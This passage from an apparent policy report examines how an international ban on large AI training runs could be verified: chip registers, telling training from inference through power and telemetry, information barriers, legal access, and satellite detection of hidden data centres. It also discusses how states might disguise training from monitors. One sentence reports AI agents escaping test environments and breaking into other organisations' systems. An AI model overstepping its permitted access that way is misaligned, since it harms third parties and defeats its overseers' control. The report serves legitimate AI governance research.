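Chips are separate items, so inspectors can count them without the measurement errors of a plutonium plant and can use the IAEA's sampling formula. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 registered chips and 100 are missing. To have a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one missing chip, an inspector would need to check

n = 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) ≈ 295 chips

If the share of missing chips stays the same, the required sample hardly grows with the stock. With 10 million chips and 1 percent missing, 300 checks would be enough. But that 1 percent is 100,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit, in 12 days at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent of maximum speed, the run would take 29 days.

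Inspectors would have to check many more chips to catch smaller losses. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that millions of AI chips existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody was tracking them centrally. The table uses an illustrative stock of 10 million H100s and the faster of the two speeds.

| Missing chips | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
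|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 295,000 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | 1.7 million | 2 years | 200 years |

An inspectorate could manage tens of thousands of checks a year. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items annually, in addition to checking seals. He calculates that inspectors would need between 58,000 and 580,000 checks to have a 90 percent chance of finding a loss of 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a stock of 2.5 billion. Separately, he assumes that AI chips produce the entire output of the world economy and that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. The interruptions would then cost about 0.006 percent of world output, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections. Baker calls these figures extremely rough, but they suggest that cost would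 not be the main obstacle to checking registered chips.

Mistakes in the register could be a bigger problem. Suppose one entry in a thousand is wrong for innocent reasons, such as a mistyped serial number or a chip that someone threw away without reporting it. A stock of 10 million chips would then show 10,000 apparent losses. If a state had also hidden 1,000 chips, a sample of 30,000 would turn up about 33 discrepancies, of which only about three would come from the hidden chips. Inspectors would have to investigate all 33, and the state could claim that each was an innocent mistake. Chips would therefore have their own version of material unaccounted for (MUF), caused by poor records instead of imprecise instruments.

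Sampling can show that a registered chip is missing, but no number of checks would reveal one that was never on the register.

### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is simply a weight. An equivalent for chips would have to include time, because a few chips can do the same computation as many if they run for longer. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes one H100 about 11,700 days at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. The significant quantity for the MIRI limit would therefore be

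number of chips × days out of sight ≈ 11,700 H100-days

That could be 130 chips for 90 days, or 11,700 chips for one day. If only runs of 10^26 FLOP were dangerous, the quantity would be a hundred times larger, or 13,000 chips for 90 days. Unlike the plutonium in a bomb, the chips could be reused after a run.

This leaves very little time for detection. Even plutonium metal takes at least a week to turn into bomb components, but chips in a working data centre need no conversion. Ten thousand misused chips could pass the limit in little more than a day. A register updated every 90 days would be far too slow to catch this, so large sites would need continuous monitoring.

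The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, and the IAEA has used the same figure for decades. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability would fall as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that required 130 chips would require about five after three years. The MIRI draft restricts AI research partly to prevent this.

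Other changes could lower the threshold. The limits are based on the assumption that the danger lies in training a new model from scratch. If it came from modifying or running an existing model, far fewer chips might be enough. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each doing the work of one with 100,000. They think a government determined to cheat would do this even if it cost 30 percent more. Inspectors would then have to compare the total number of unaccounted-for chips in a country with the significant quantity, and could not dismiss a small gap at one site. If gaming processors became useful for such pooled training, the register might have to cover those in private homes.

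The draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Each reduction in the limits would bring more chips and owners under inspection, so each would probably be harder to agree on than the last.

### Chips already sold and smuggled

Some proposals would track only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon make up most of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues reject this because the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. A hundred thousand untracked H100s could train the same model whether the world had 5 million chips or 50 million.

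Under the proposal, inspectors would track down existing chips in order of cluster size, largest first. They would have every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The remaining clusters, down to 16 H100-equivalents, would take two years. These deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. The largest clusters could reach that total within hours, but governments already know where most of them are.

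Governments would find chips mainly through compulsory declarations and several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. They could also buy chips from small owners or offer them cheap electricity in a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues expect the search to become difficult below about 100 chips. Their timetable depends on extensive preparation before the treaty takes effect and on governments honestly searching their own territory.

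Sales records are least useful where buyers have hidden the destination. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a black market has developed in response. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. They do not explain how they got this range, and its width shows how little outsiders know. If someone can run them together, even 100,000 H100s amount to more than eight significant quantities per day of use.

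Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A register would therefore have to start with the company's sales records, but they could not show where every chip had ended up.

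People who hold smuggled chips now have reason to hide them from the United States, and the Chinese government has little reason to expose them. If China joined a treaty banning AI development, it would have promised to find and declare these chips, and it could offer their owners an amnesty. But smuggled chips would be ideal for a government that wanted a secret reserve, because no official record connects them to their current owner.

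Inspectors could at least estimate how many were missing by drawing up a material balance for the whole world:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips found

Factory records should give a fairly good figure for the first term, which could be checked against the number of memory units sold. The second is less certain, since nobody has had to certify the destruction of old chips. The balance also couldn't show which country had the missing chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find, because from a distance they look like any other computer hardware. Chips also leave no equivalent of the uranium dust that revealed Iran's work at Kalaye Electric.

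## Could inspectors tell what a declared data centre is computing?

Even with a perfect register, inspectors would know only where the chips are. The same H100 can answer customers' questions in the morning and help train a banned model in the afternoon, and neither job changes the chip in a way that could be measured later. Inspectors therefore have to observe a computation while it runs or rely on records made at the time. Enrichment, by contrast, changes the uranium itself. Inspectors found particles at Fordow enriched beyond the declared level, and a laboratory could have made the same measurement months later.

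The MIRI draft treaty limits training, which changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It allows inference, which is running a finished model. Inspectors would therefore have to tell the two apart and, where some training is allowed, measure how much. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks and adds a third, checking details such as what data went into a model or whether the developer ran certain safety tests.

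### Training records and recomputation

The best-known early design is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. First, at random moments, the chip's built-in software takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from those numbers. The hash reveals nothing about the weights, but anyone who later obtains the weights can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches.

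The developer keeps a record of each training run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at intervals (checkpoints). Inspectors collect hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the owner to explain them. If a chip was running a declared model, its hash should match that model's weights. If it was training, the owner has to produce the transcript for that run. A hash that the owner can't explain suggests a hidden run.

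Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips declares only inference, but its owner trains a model on 1,000 of them for 12 days, long enough to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP. If each chip takes a snapshot about once a day, almost all of the 1,000 will hold several unexplained hashes. An inspector would need the logs of about 30 chips to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one used for training, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. If the owner instead used 100 chips for four months, the inspector would need the logs of about 295.

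The owner might also hand over a false record that leaves out some of the training or substitutes harmless data. To test for this, inspectors load one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps and see whether they arrive at the next. If a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and 100 are false, repeating 30 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false stretch and takes 3 percent of the original computation. If only 10 are false, inspectors would have to repeat 259, or about a quarter of the run, for the same chance.

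*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) had already described this kind of check, but for people who want to prove that they did some work. In one of its examples, a company spreads training over several machines and wants to check that each did its share. Under a ban, a data centre's owner may instead want to hide work. Evidence that the data centre did the declared computation doesn't show that it did nothing else, which is why Shavit's design also needs the chip logs and a register of chips.

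Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow as training continues. Any difference in the weights changes their hash, so inspectors who compared hashes would have to make developers use software that keeps the order the same, which can slow training. Inspectors could instead compare the weights directly and accept small differences, but a forger could exploit that tolerance.

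The chips that Shavit's design needs aren't ready. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), most hardware still lacks full on-chip governance functions. The unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) included how to detect large training runs while protecting the developer's privacy and how to reliably tell training from inference. Researchers have since made progress on telling whether a chip is training.

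### Recognising training by its power use

Training a large model makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle, about once a second. In each step, the chips run a batch of data through the model, work backwards to calculate how to change the weights, and then exchange results before starting the next step. Power use is high while they calculate and falls while they exchange results. Inference has no shared cycle like this, because requests start and finish at different times.

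Nvidia chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and a few similar readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining. A classifier trained on these readings told training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

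They then spent five rounds disguising training runs and improving the classifier. To imitate an inspector facing an unfamiliar trick, they tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguise after leaving that family out of its training data. It did well on most, but accuracy on the hardest fell to between 43 and 87 percent. Their largest machines had eight chips, so the results may not apply to a cluster with thousands of chips.

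The classifier also misclassified about 3 percent of other work as training. At that rate, a data centre that ran 1,000 inference jobs would set off about 30 false alarms, and inspectors would face the same trade-off as at a plutonium plant. The party under inspection owns the chips, and Rahman and Tajdari say their method works against a data centre's owner only if the hardware prevents the owner from switching off or falsifying the readings.

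A meter on the building's power supply avoids this dependence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the training rhythm in simulated readings of a whole facility's power use. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a changing frequency. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

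| Evidence | Position of the sensor | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp, cited by Kimpson and colleagues) | Power cable of one chip | 97% accuracy | Works against many, but not all |
| Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Inside the chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Power meter, simulated (Kimpson and colleagues) | Facility supply | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected in a day |

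The five-minute test has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an inspector who reacted to each alarm would respond to about three false ones a day. The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, or one false alarm in nearly three years at a site tested every day. Across 1,000 sites, that would be about one a day, which an inspectorate could probably handle.

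Disguising a training run also takes more computation. Only one of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tried defeated the detector, and in small training experiments it raised the computation needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. For a model that normally takes 10^24 FLOP, the same increase would stretch a run on 10,000 H100s from just over a day to between two and four days. A government that wanted the model badly enough would accept the delay, so the extra computation helps mainly by giving inspectors more time.

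These results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data centre, and nobody has yet tried the detector in a real one. It detects chips that work in step and follow a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, may spend much of its computation generating those attempts and so look partly like inference. Seismologists could calibrate their methods on recordings of many known nuclear tests. Inspectors would need comparable recordings from real clusters, including clusters where someone was trying to hide training.

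### Network taps and a trusted cluster

A power meter can suggest that a site is training a model but can't identify the model. The six-layer study by Baker and colleagues proposes network taps for this, which record the data passing between groups of chips. Training across many groups normally requires large exchanges of data at every step, while much less has to pass between groups that each serve their own copy of a finished model.

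Taps can also support recomputation. They store hashes of the traffic, which prevents the owner from changing its account later. Inspectors choose a period at random, and the owner gives the program and inputs for that period to a separate cluster that both sides trust. The cluster repeats the work and reports only whether the output matches. The check covers inference as well as training, and it doesn't depend on trusting the chips' own reports.

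With enough of these checks, inspectors could draw up a material balance for computation:

unexplained computation = capacity of the chips − verified work

The uncertainty in this balance would matter as much as it does for plutonium. If inspectors could account for the chips' time only to within 5 percent, up to 500 H100-days could go unexplained every day in a data centre with 10,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. With 100,000 chips it would take less than two and a half days. Chips also spend time idle or waiting for data, and inspectors would have to distinguish those gaps from hidden work.

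Baker and colleagues count taps among the technologies that need more development and testing. The taps would have to keep up with very fast connections, and the trusted cluster would need hardware that neither side could secretly alter.

Limiting the connections between chips could also make large training runs impractical. O'Gara and colleagues discuss fixed sets, in which a small group of chips can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. A set of eight H100s would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP by itself, but could still run many models. The protection weakens as developers learn to train over slower connections. Operators also need a way to replace broken chips that doesn't let them enlarge the set.

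### Chips that report on themselves

The most ambitious designs put monitoring hardware inside the chip package. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that handles everything going in or out. The second processor could combine reports from many chips and certify that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign such statements. It could also be set up to block forbidden work, or to stop the chip unless the owner installed an approved update every few months.

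Some of the technology needed to check what a data centre is computing already exists. The H100 can encrypt data passing between the chip and the rest of the computer, but O'Gara and colleagues say it would probably need extra encryption hardware for the fast links between chips, which training runs on thousands of chips depend on. Petrie and colleagues say that strong physical security and the software for checking claims could take several years. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to three years for simpler hardware, including installation, which is only slightly better.

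Even a perfect device could identify only the computation, not the user's purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws, which its user might want to repair or exploit. This matters less for a ban on training above a fixed limit than for rules about how people use models. But a state that makes its own chips could leave the devices out of new chips, so inspectors would still have to watch the factories.

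### Asking the staff

Three of the six verification layers in the study by Baker and colleagues rely on people, through measures such as interviews and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors could ask engineers separately what they are working on and compare their answers with each other and with the computing records. This requires no new chips and could reveal the purpose of a run, which power readings cannot. Petrie and colleagues recommend keeping whistleblower rewards and on-site inspections available because governments could introduce many such measures sooner than secure hardware.

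A defector revealed Iraq's enrichment magnets, but the case shows that a government can keep people silent for a long time. Staff may fear for their families or believe the secret work protects their country. Interviews would also become less useful if AI systems did more of the work, because fewer people would know about each run.

Combining layers of monitoring helps because a cheat has to get past all of them. If a hidden run had a 13 percent chance of escaping the power meter and a 50 percent chance of escaping interviews, it would have a 6.5 percent chance of escaping both, provided the two were independent. Chip readings and a building's power meter are less independent than they look, since both measure power and one disguise might weaken both. Interviews add more because an engineer could still reveal a run whose power use had been disguised.

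### Checking without seeing the secret

Recomputation requires the developer's training data, methods and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Neither the United States nor China would willingly show them to the other's inspectors. Arms controllers have faced the same difficulty with nuclear warheads, because an inspector needs to know that a warhead is genuine but its owner doesn't want to reveal the design.

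Their usual answer is an information barrier, a closed system in which a detector makes a detailed measurement but the inspector sees only a pass or a fail. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed one in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, describes it in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The system checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and whether the plutonium's mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

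The three parties settled for a limited claim because proving that the plutonium came from a warhead would have raised greater security concerns. They also set the loss that might matter strategically at about 1 percent of the monitored stock. An AI ban would need a much stricter standard, since 1 percent of 10 million H100s could reach the MIRI limit in about three hours.

The group's final report found no technical obstacle to using the system. By November 2001 the United States and Russia had nearly agreed on a model contract with the IAEA, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested, and the system never went into use. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. Information barriers are therefore a technical precedent, but a poor guide to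 persuading governments to adopt the technology.

Both sides also have to trust the barrier itself, which could store the owner's secrets or always show the inspector a pass. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* describes a project between 2010 and 2015 that concentrated on this problem, using a device that tests the same plutonium ratio. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary electronics make this trust hard to establish because a digital barrier may contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, any of which could hide an extra function.

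Kowitt and colleagues' own barrier has no digital processor. Its components, about 500 in all, are ordinary parts large enough to inspect one by one. It counts neutrons that arrive within two agreed time windows and shows the totals on a row of lights. In a laboratory test, it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The team acknowledges that someone could still tamper with a part before delivery, and leaves the procedure for certifying the equipment to later work.

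An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so nobody could inspect one in this way. A clamp-on power meter is much closer in complexity to Kowitt's circuit, and both governments could build their own and compare the readings. A trusted recomputation cluster is harder to authenticate because it needs chips powerful enough to repeat AI work.

Some methods of verifying warheads avoid collecting secret design information. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested parts of a method proposed by Glaser, Barak and Goldston for showing that two objects are identical. The owner preloads each neutron detector with a count that complements the expected result. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 700 to another, the owner preloads them with 700 and 300. Both detectors then end at 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing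 about the design. A different object would produce uneven totals.

The owner could choose a preload that lets a fake pass, so the inspector randomly chooses whether to use each set of detectors on the suspect object or on a warhead known to be genuine. A cheating owner has about a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping it through ten rounds.

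AI inspectors could borrow from warhead inspections the practice of releasing only a pass or a fail, for example on whether a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP. But a warhead inspector examines an object that the owner has chosen to present, while a data-centre inspector has to rule out forbidden work among everything the chips have done, including work the owner has not presented. An information barrier can protect the secrets in a sample of that work, but taps, meters or chip logs must first ensure that the sample is drawn from all of it.

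### Legal access to AI companies

Governments have begun to get access to AI models by law and by agreement, mostly to test what the models can do. The European Union's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

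*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows an evaluation when other information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks on a European scale. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can request the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model. Their access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The European Commission can also make a company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. It may appoint outside experts, who must be independent of the company and protect its secrets.

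On paper, this is deeper access than IAEA inspectors get at many centrifuge plants, where they work mostly outside the halls. But the access applies to a particular model, so the Commission has to know that the model exists. The rules do not set up continuous monitoring of a data centre's chips.

The first serious dispute is about research. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still studying the replies in early December and might open formal investigations that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents during testing. A ban on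 development could not exempt research, because it would mainly target models that no customer has yet used.

In the United States, government testers get access to AI models through agreements with the companies. In May 2026 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so testers can see what the models are capable of. These tests cover only models that a company hands over, so they can't reveal a training run it doesn't disclose.

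Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause and proposes slower development under supervision instead, but the evaluators could also do much of the work that a ban would require.

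An evaluator who worked at a company every day could see which projects were getting computing time, ask about a large unexplained allocation and get to know the engineers. The IAEA's inspection limits allow a comparable presence at large plutonium plants. But daily contact could make evaluators reluctant to accuse people they work with, and they would still need independent records to check what the company told them.

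If a ban binds both the United States and China, who employs the evaluators matters as much as what they can access. Neither government would be satisfied by the other's assurance that its own companies were complying. The MIRI draft therefore has US and Chinese inspectors approve and monitor permitted training runs. Companies would have to admit people who answer to a rival government, which neither the EU's rules nor CAISI's agreements require.

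## Could a secret AI data centre be detected from outside?

Checking a declared data centre requires inspectors or instruments on site. A government that wanted to break a ban could avoid them by training its model in a building it had never declared. Other countries would then have to detect that building from a distance, as seismologists detect underground nuclear tests.

Unlike a nuclear explosion, a training run releases no material and produces no distinctive signal that crosses a border. Its closest equivalent to a seismic wave is the rhythmic swing in its power use. Kimpson and colleagues note that these swings are large enough for grid operators to treat them as an engineering problem. But their method requires a meter on the facility's power supply, so it works only at a facility that has already been found.

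Outsiders therefore have to look for the data centre itself, through its construction, power supply, cooling equipment, purchases and staff. This is closer to how foreign intelligence agencies found Natanz than to how the test-ban network works.

### The size of the target

An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, one chip working for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs

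0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days therefore needs about 29,000 H100s. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly 1.4 with its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the site draws

29,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 41 megawatts (MW)

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s.

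Using other chips would considerably change the power needed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates the power and computing speed of individual sites in its log *AI data centers updates* (2026). Dividing power by speed gives about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at a site with Google's chips and 3.7 at Huawei's site in Wuhu, which mixes Huawei chips with a slower Nvidia model. The same run would need 21 MW at the first rate and 108 MW at the second, before cooling, so a Chinese project that had to rely on domestic chips would be easier to find.

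The training limit a ban sets matters even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed agreements whose training limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The table shows what a 100-day run at each limit would require.

| Limit on training | Proposals with this limit | H100s for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | One other | 2,900 | 4 MW |
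| 10^26 FLOP | None (the example above) | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Two others | 290,000 | 410 MW |

### What else draws 41 megawatts

41 MW is small by the standards of the AI industry. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1,037 MW for its computers alone, 25 times as much.

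Many other sites use power on this scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. They also cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably left out many in China. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run day and night. Someone with access to a utility's records could list suspect sites, but could not tell from the size of the load which of them was being used to train a model.

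### What satellites and permits have found

Epoch AI has shown how much outsiders can learn about large sites without special access. It finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and databases, then studies them with satellite images, building permits and sometimes drone or thermal images. If it knows the number and type of chips, it calculates the site's power from them. Otherwise it often infers the power from the visible cooling equipment, a less reliable method. It covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads.

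Epoch AI says that an estimate of a site's power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For a site estimated at 1,000 MW, that range is about 710 to 1,400 MW, so an additional 41 MW cluster inside it would fall within the margin of error. Epoch AI also says that sites below 100 MW are harder to find. It generally includes only sites that will eventually exceed about that size, though its threshold is lower outside the United States.

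Epoch AI's tracker is a poor test of how well anyone could find a secret site. Most of the data centres it covers are in the United States, where companies advertise their projects and local governments publish permits, and a covert project would provide neither. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had located facilities containing only 15 percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in existence, though it was looking only for large facilities.

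An image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 provides a more direct test. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Cooling explains the difference. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and at 10 MW removing it takes cooling towers or large chillers. A 10 MW facility can fit into 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower would be unusual on a building that small, since only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

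Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one small sample can't establish how reliable this method is. False alarms could also be a problem when searching a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million buildings, analysts would have to rule out 10,000 sites.

Heat can show whether machinery is running. xAI brought 35 gas turbines to its Memphis data centre without permits and later applied for permits for 15. In April 2025 an environmental group commissioned a flight with a thermal camera, which showed 33 of the turbines giving off heat, according to Gas Outlook (2026). Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes how journalists later used a thermal drone at the company's turbine site in Southaven, Mississippi. Tracking by permits would have missed the Memphis turbines altogether. But the data centre's location was already known, and the camera could show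 only that its power plant was working.

### How likely is detection?

The published estimates are judgements of how detectable a data centre of a given size would be, and they don't include probabilities. The table compares two of them and adds the time each cluster would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP at the speed used above.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Ease of finding (Scher and colleagues) | Satellites, site not concealed (Koopmanschap and Barten) | Satellites, site concealed (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
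|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | Easy | Work | Work partly |
| 10,000 | 10 months | Probably fairly easy | Work | Fail |
| 1,000 | 8 years | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| 100 | 80 years | Difficult below this size | Fail | Fail |

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that finding the large ones would take days or weeks. Scher and Thiergart are less confident, writing that searching for secret data centres may work above 50,000 chips but is unlikely to be the main method of verification, because a state could too easily hide AI chips among other computers. These views probably differ because they concern different kinds of site. Companies built most existing data centres and had no reason to hide them, so intelligence agencies should be able to find them. A site that a government designed to be secret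 is harder to find, and there is no public record of anyone having done so.

The 29,000-chip site falls in the range where concealment matters most. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also try to use sales data to set an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. That limit is too high to be reassuring, because a million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

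The chance of detection also depends on how long the project lasts. Suppose that foreign agencies have a 5 percent chance of noticing a site in any given month. This figure is only an illustration. The chance that they notice it within n months is

1 − 0.95^n

If the chips are already in place, a 100-day run has a 16 percent chance of being discovered before it ends. If the government first has to spend two years building the site, the chance rises to 75 percent, and most of that chance comes before training starts. A site is also most conspicuous during construction. Teague and colleagues found this even for underwater data centres, where satellites and ship tracking would be more likely to reveal the building work than the heat.

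Natanz and Fordow stayed secret for two to three years, which would be long enough for several 100-day training runs. A project that started from an existing model might need far less time and power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that early warning could be very difficult if a small amount of further training were enough.

### Knowing what a building computes

Finding a data centre does not show what it is for. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) mapped 403 very large data centres in the United States, using aerial and satellite images to check each building's shape, the campus layout and the electrical equipment nearby. Many such sites do ordinary cloud computing. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) tried to identify the AI sites with a statistical model based on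 features such as power capacity, cooling and equipment density. The model gives each site a score for how closely it resembles known AI data centres. According to the paper, this score is neither a calibrated probability nor an estimate of how much of a site's electricity goes to AI.

Even at a known AI site, the chips can be hard to identify from outside. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW. At the lower capacity, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 55 days instead of 30.

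Knowing about the chips would also not reveal whether they were training a model. This uncertainty matters most to a government considering an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they don't have to rely on espionage alone and are less likely to disable a data centre that only serves consumers.

In the MIRI draft, any undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is a violation whatever it computes, so inspectors would only need to find the chips, though they would still have to get inside the site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal. No state has ever requested such an inspection.

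### Informants, intercepts and purchases

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to human sources, because a government can disguise a building. Hiding a data centre underground or in a false factory also requires extra contractors, any of whom might talk.

An AI project can nevertheless have a small staff. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. The American atomic bomb project employed about 130,000 people at its peak (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). The Nuclear Secrecy Blog puts total hires at around 610,000, because workers at the big sites came and went. The comparison is not quite fair, as the bomb figures include builders and guards while the AI lists leave out the people who build and maintain data centres. But the number of specialists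 who understand an AI project's purpose could be in the hundreds.

The effect on secrecy can be estimated roughly. If each of n people independently has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a project in a year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^n

This gives 25 percent for 287 people and 71 percent for 1,254. For the bomb project's 130,000 workers it is nearly 100 percent, yet the American public learned of the project only when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. The country was at war, and most of the workers had not known what they were making. Soviet intelligence, however, did have informants inside the project. The number of people who know the secret, and whether a foreign intelligence service can reach them, therefore matters more than the total number of workers.

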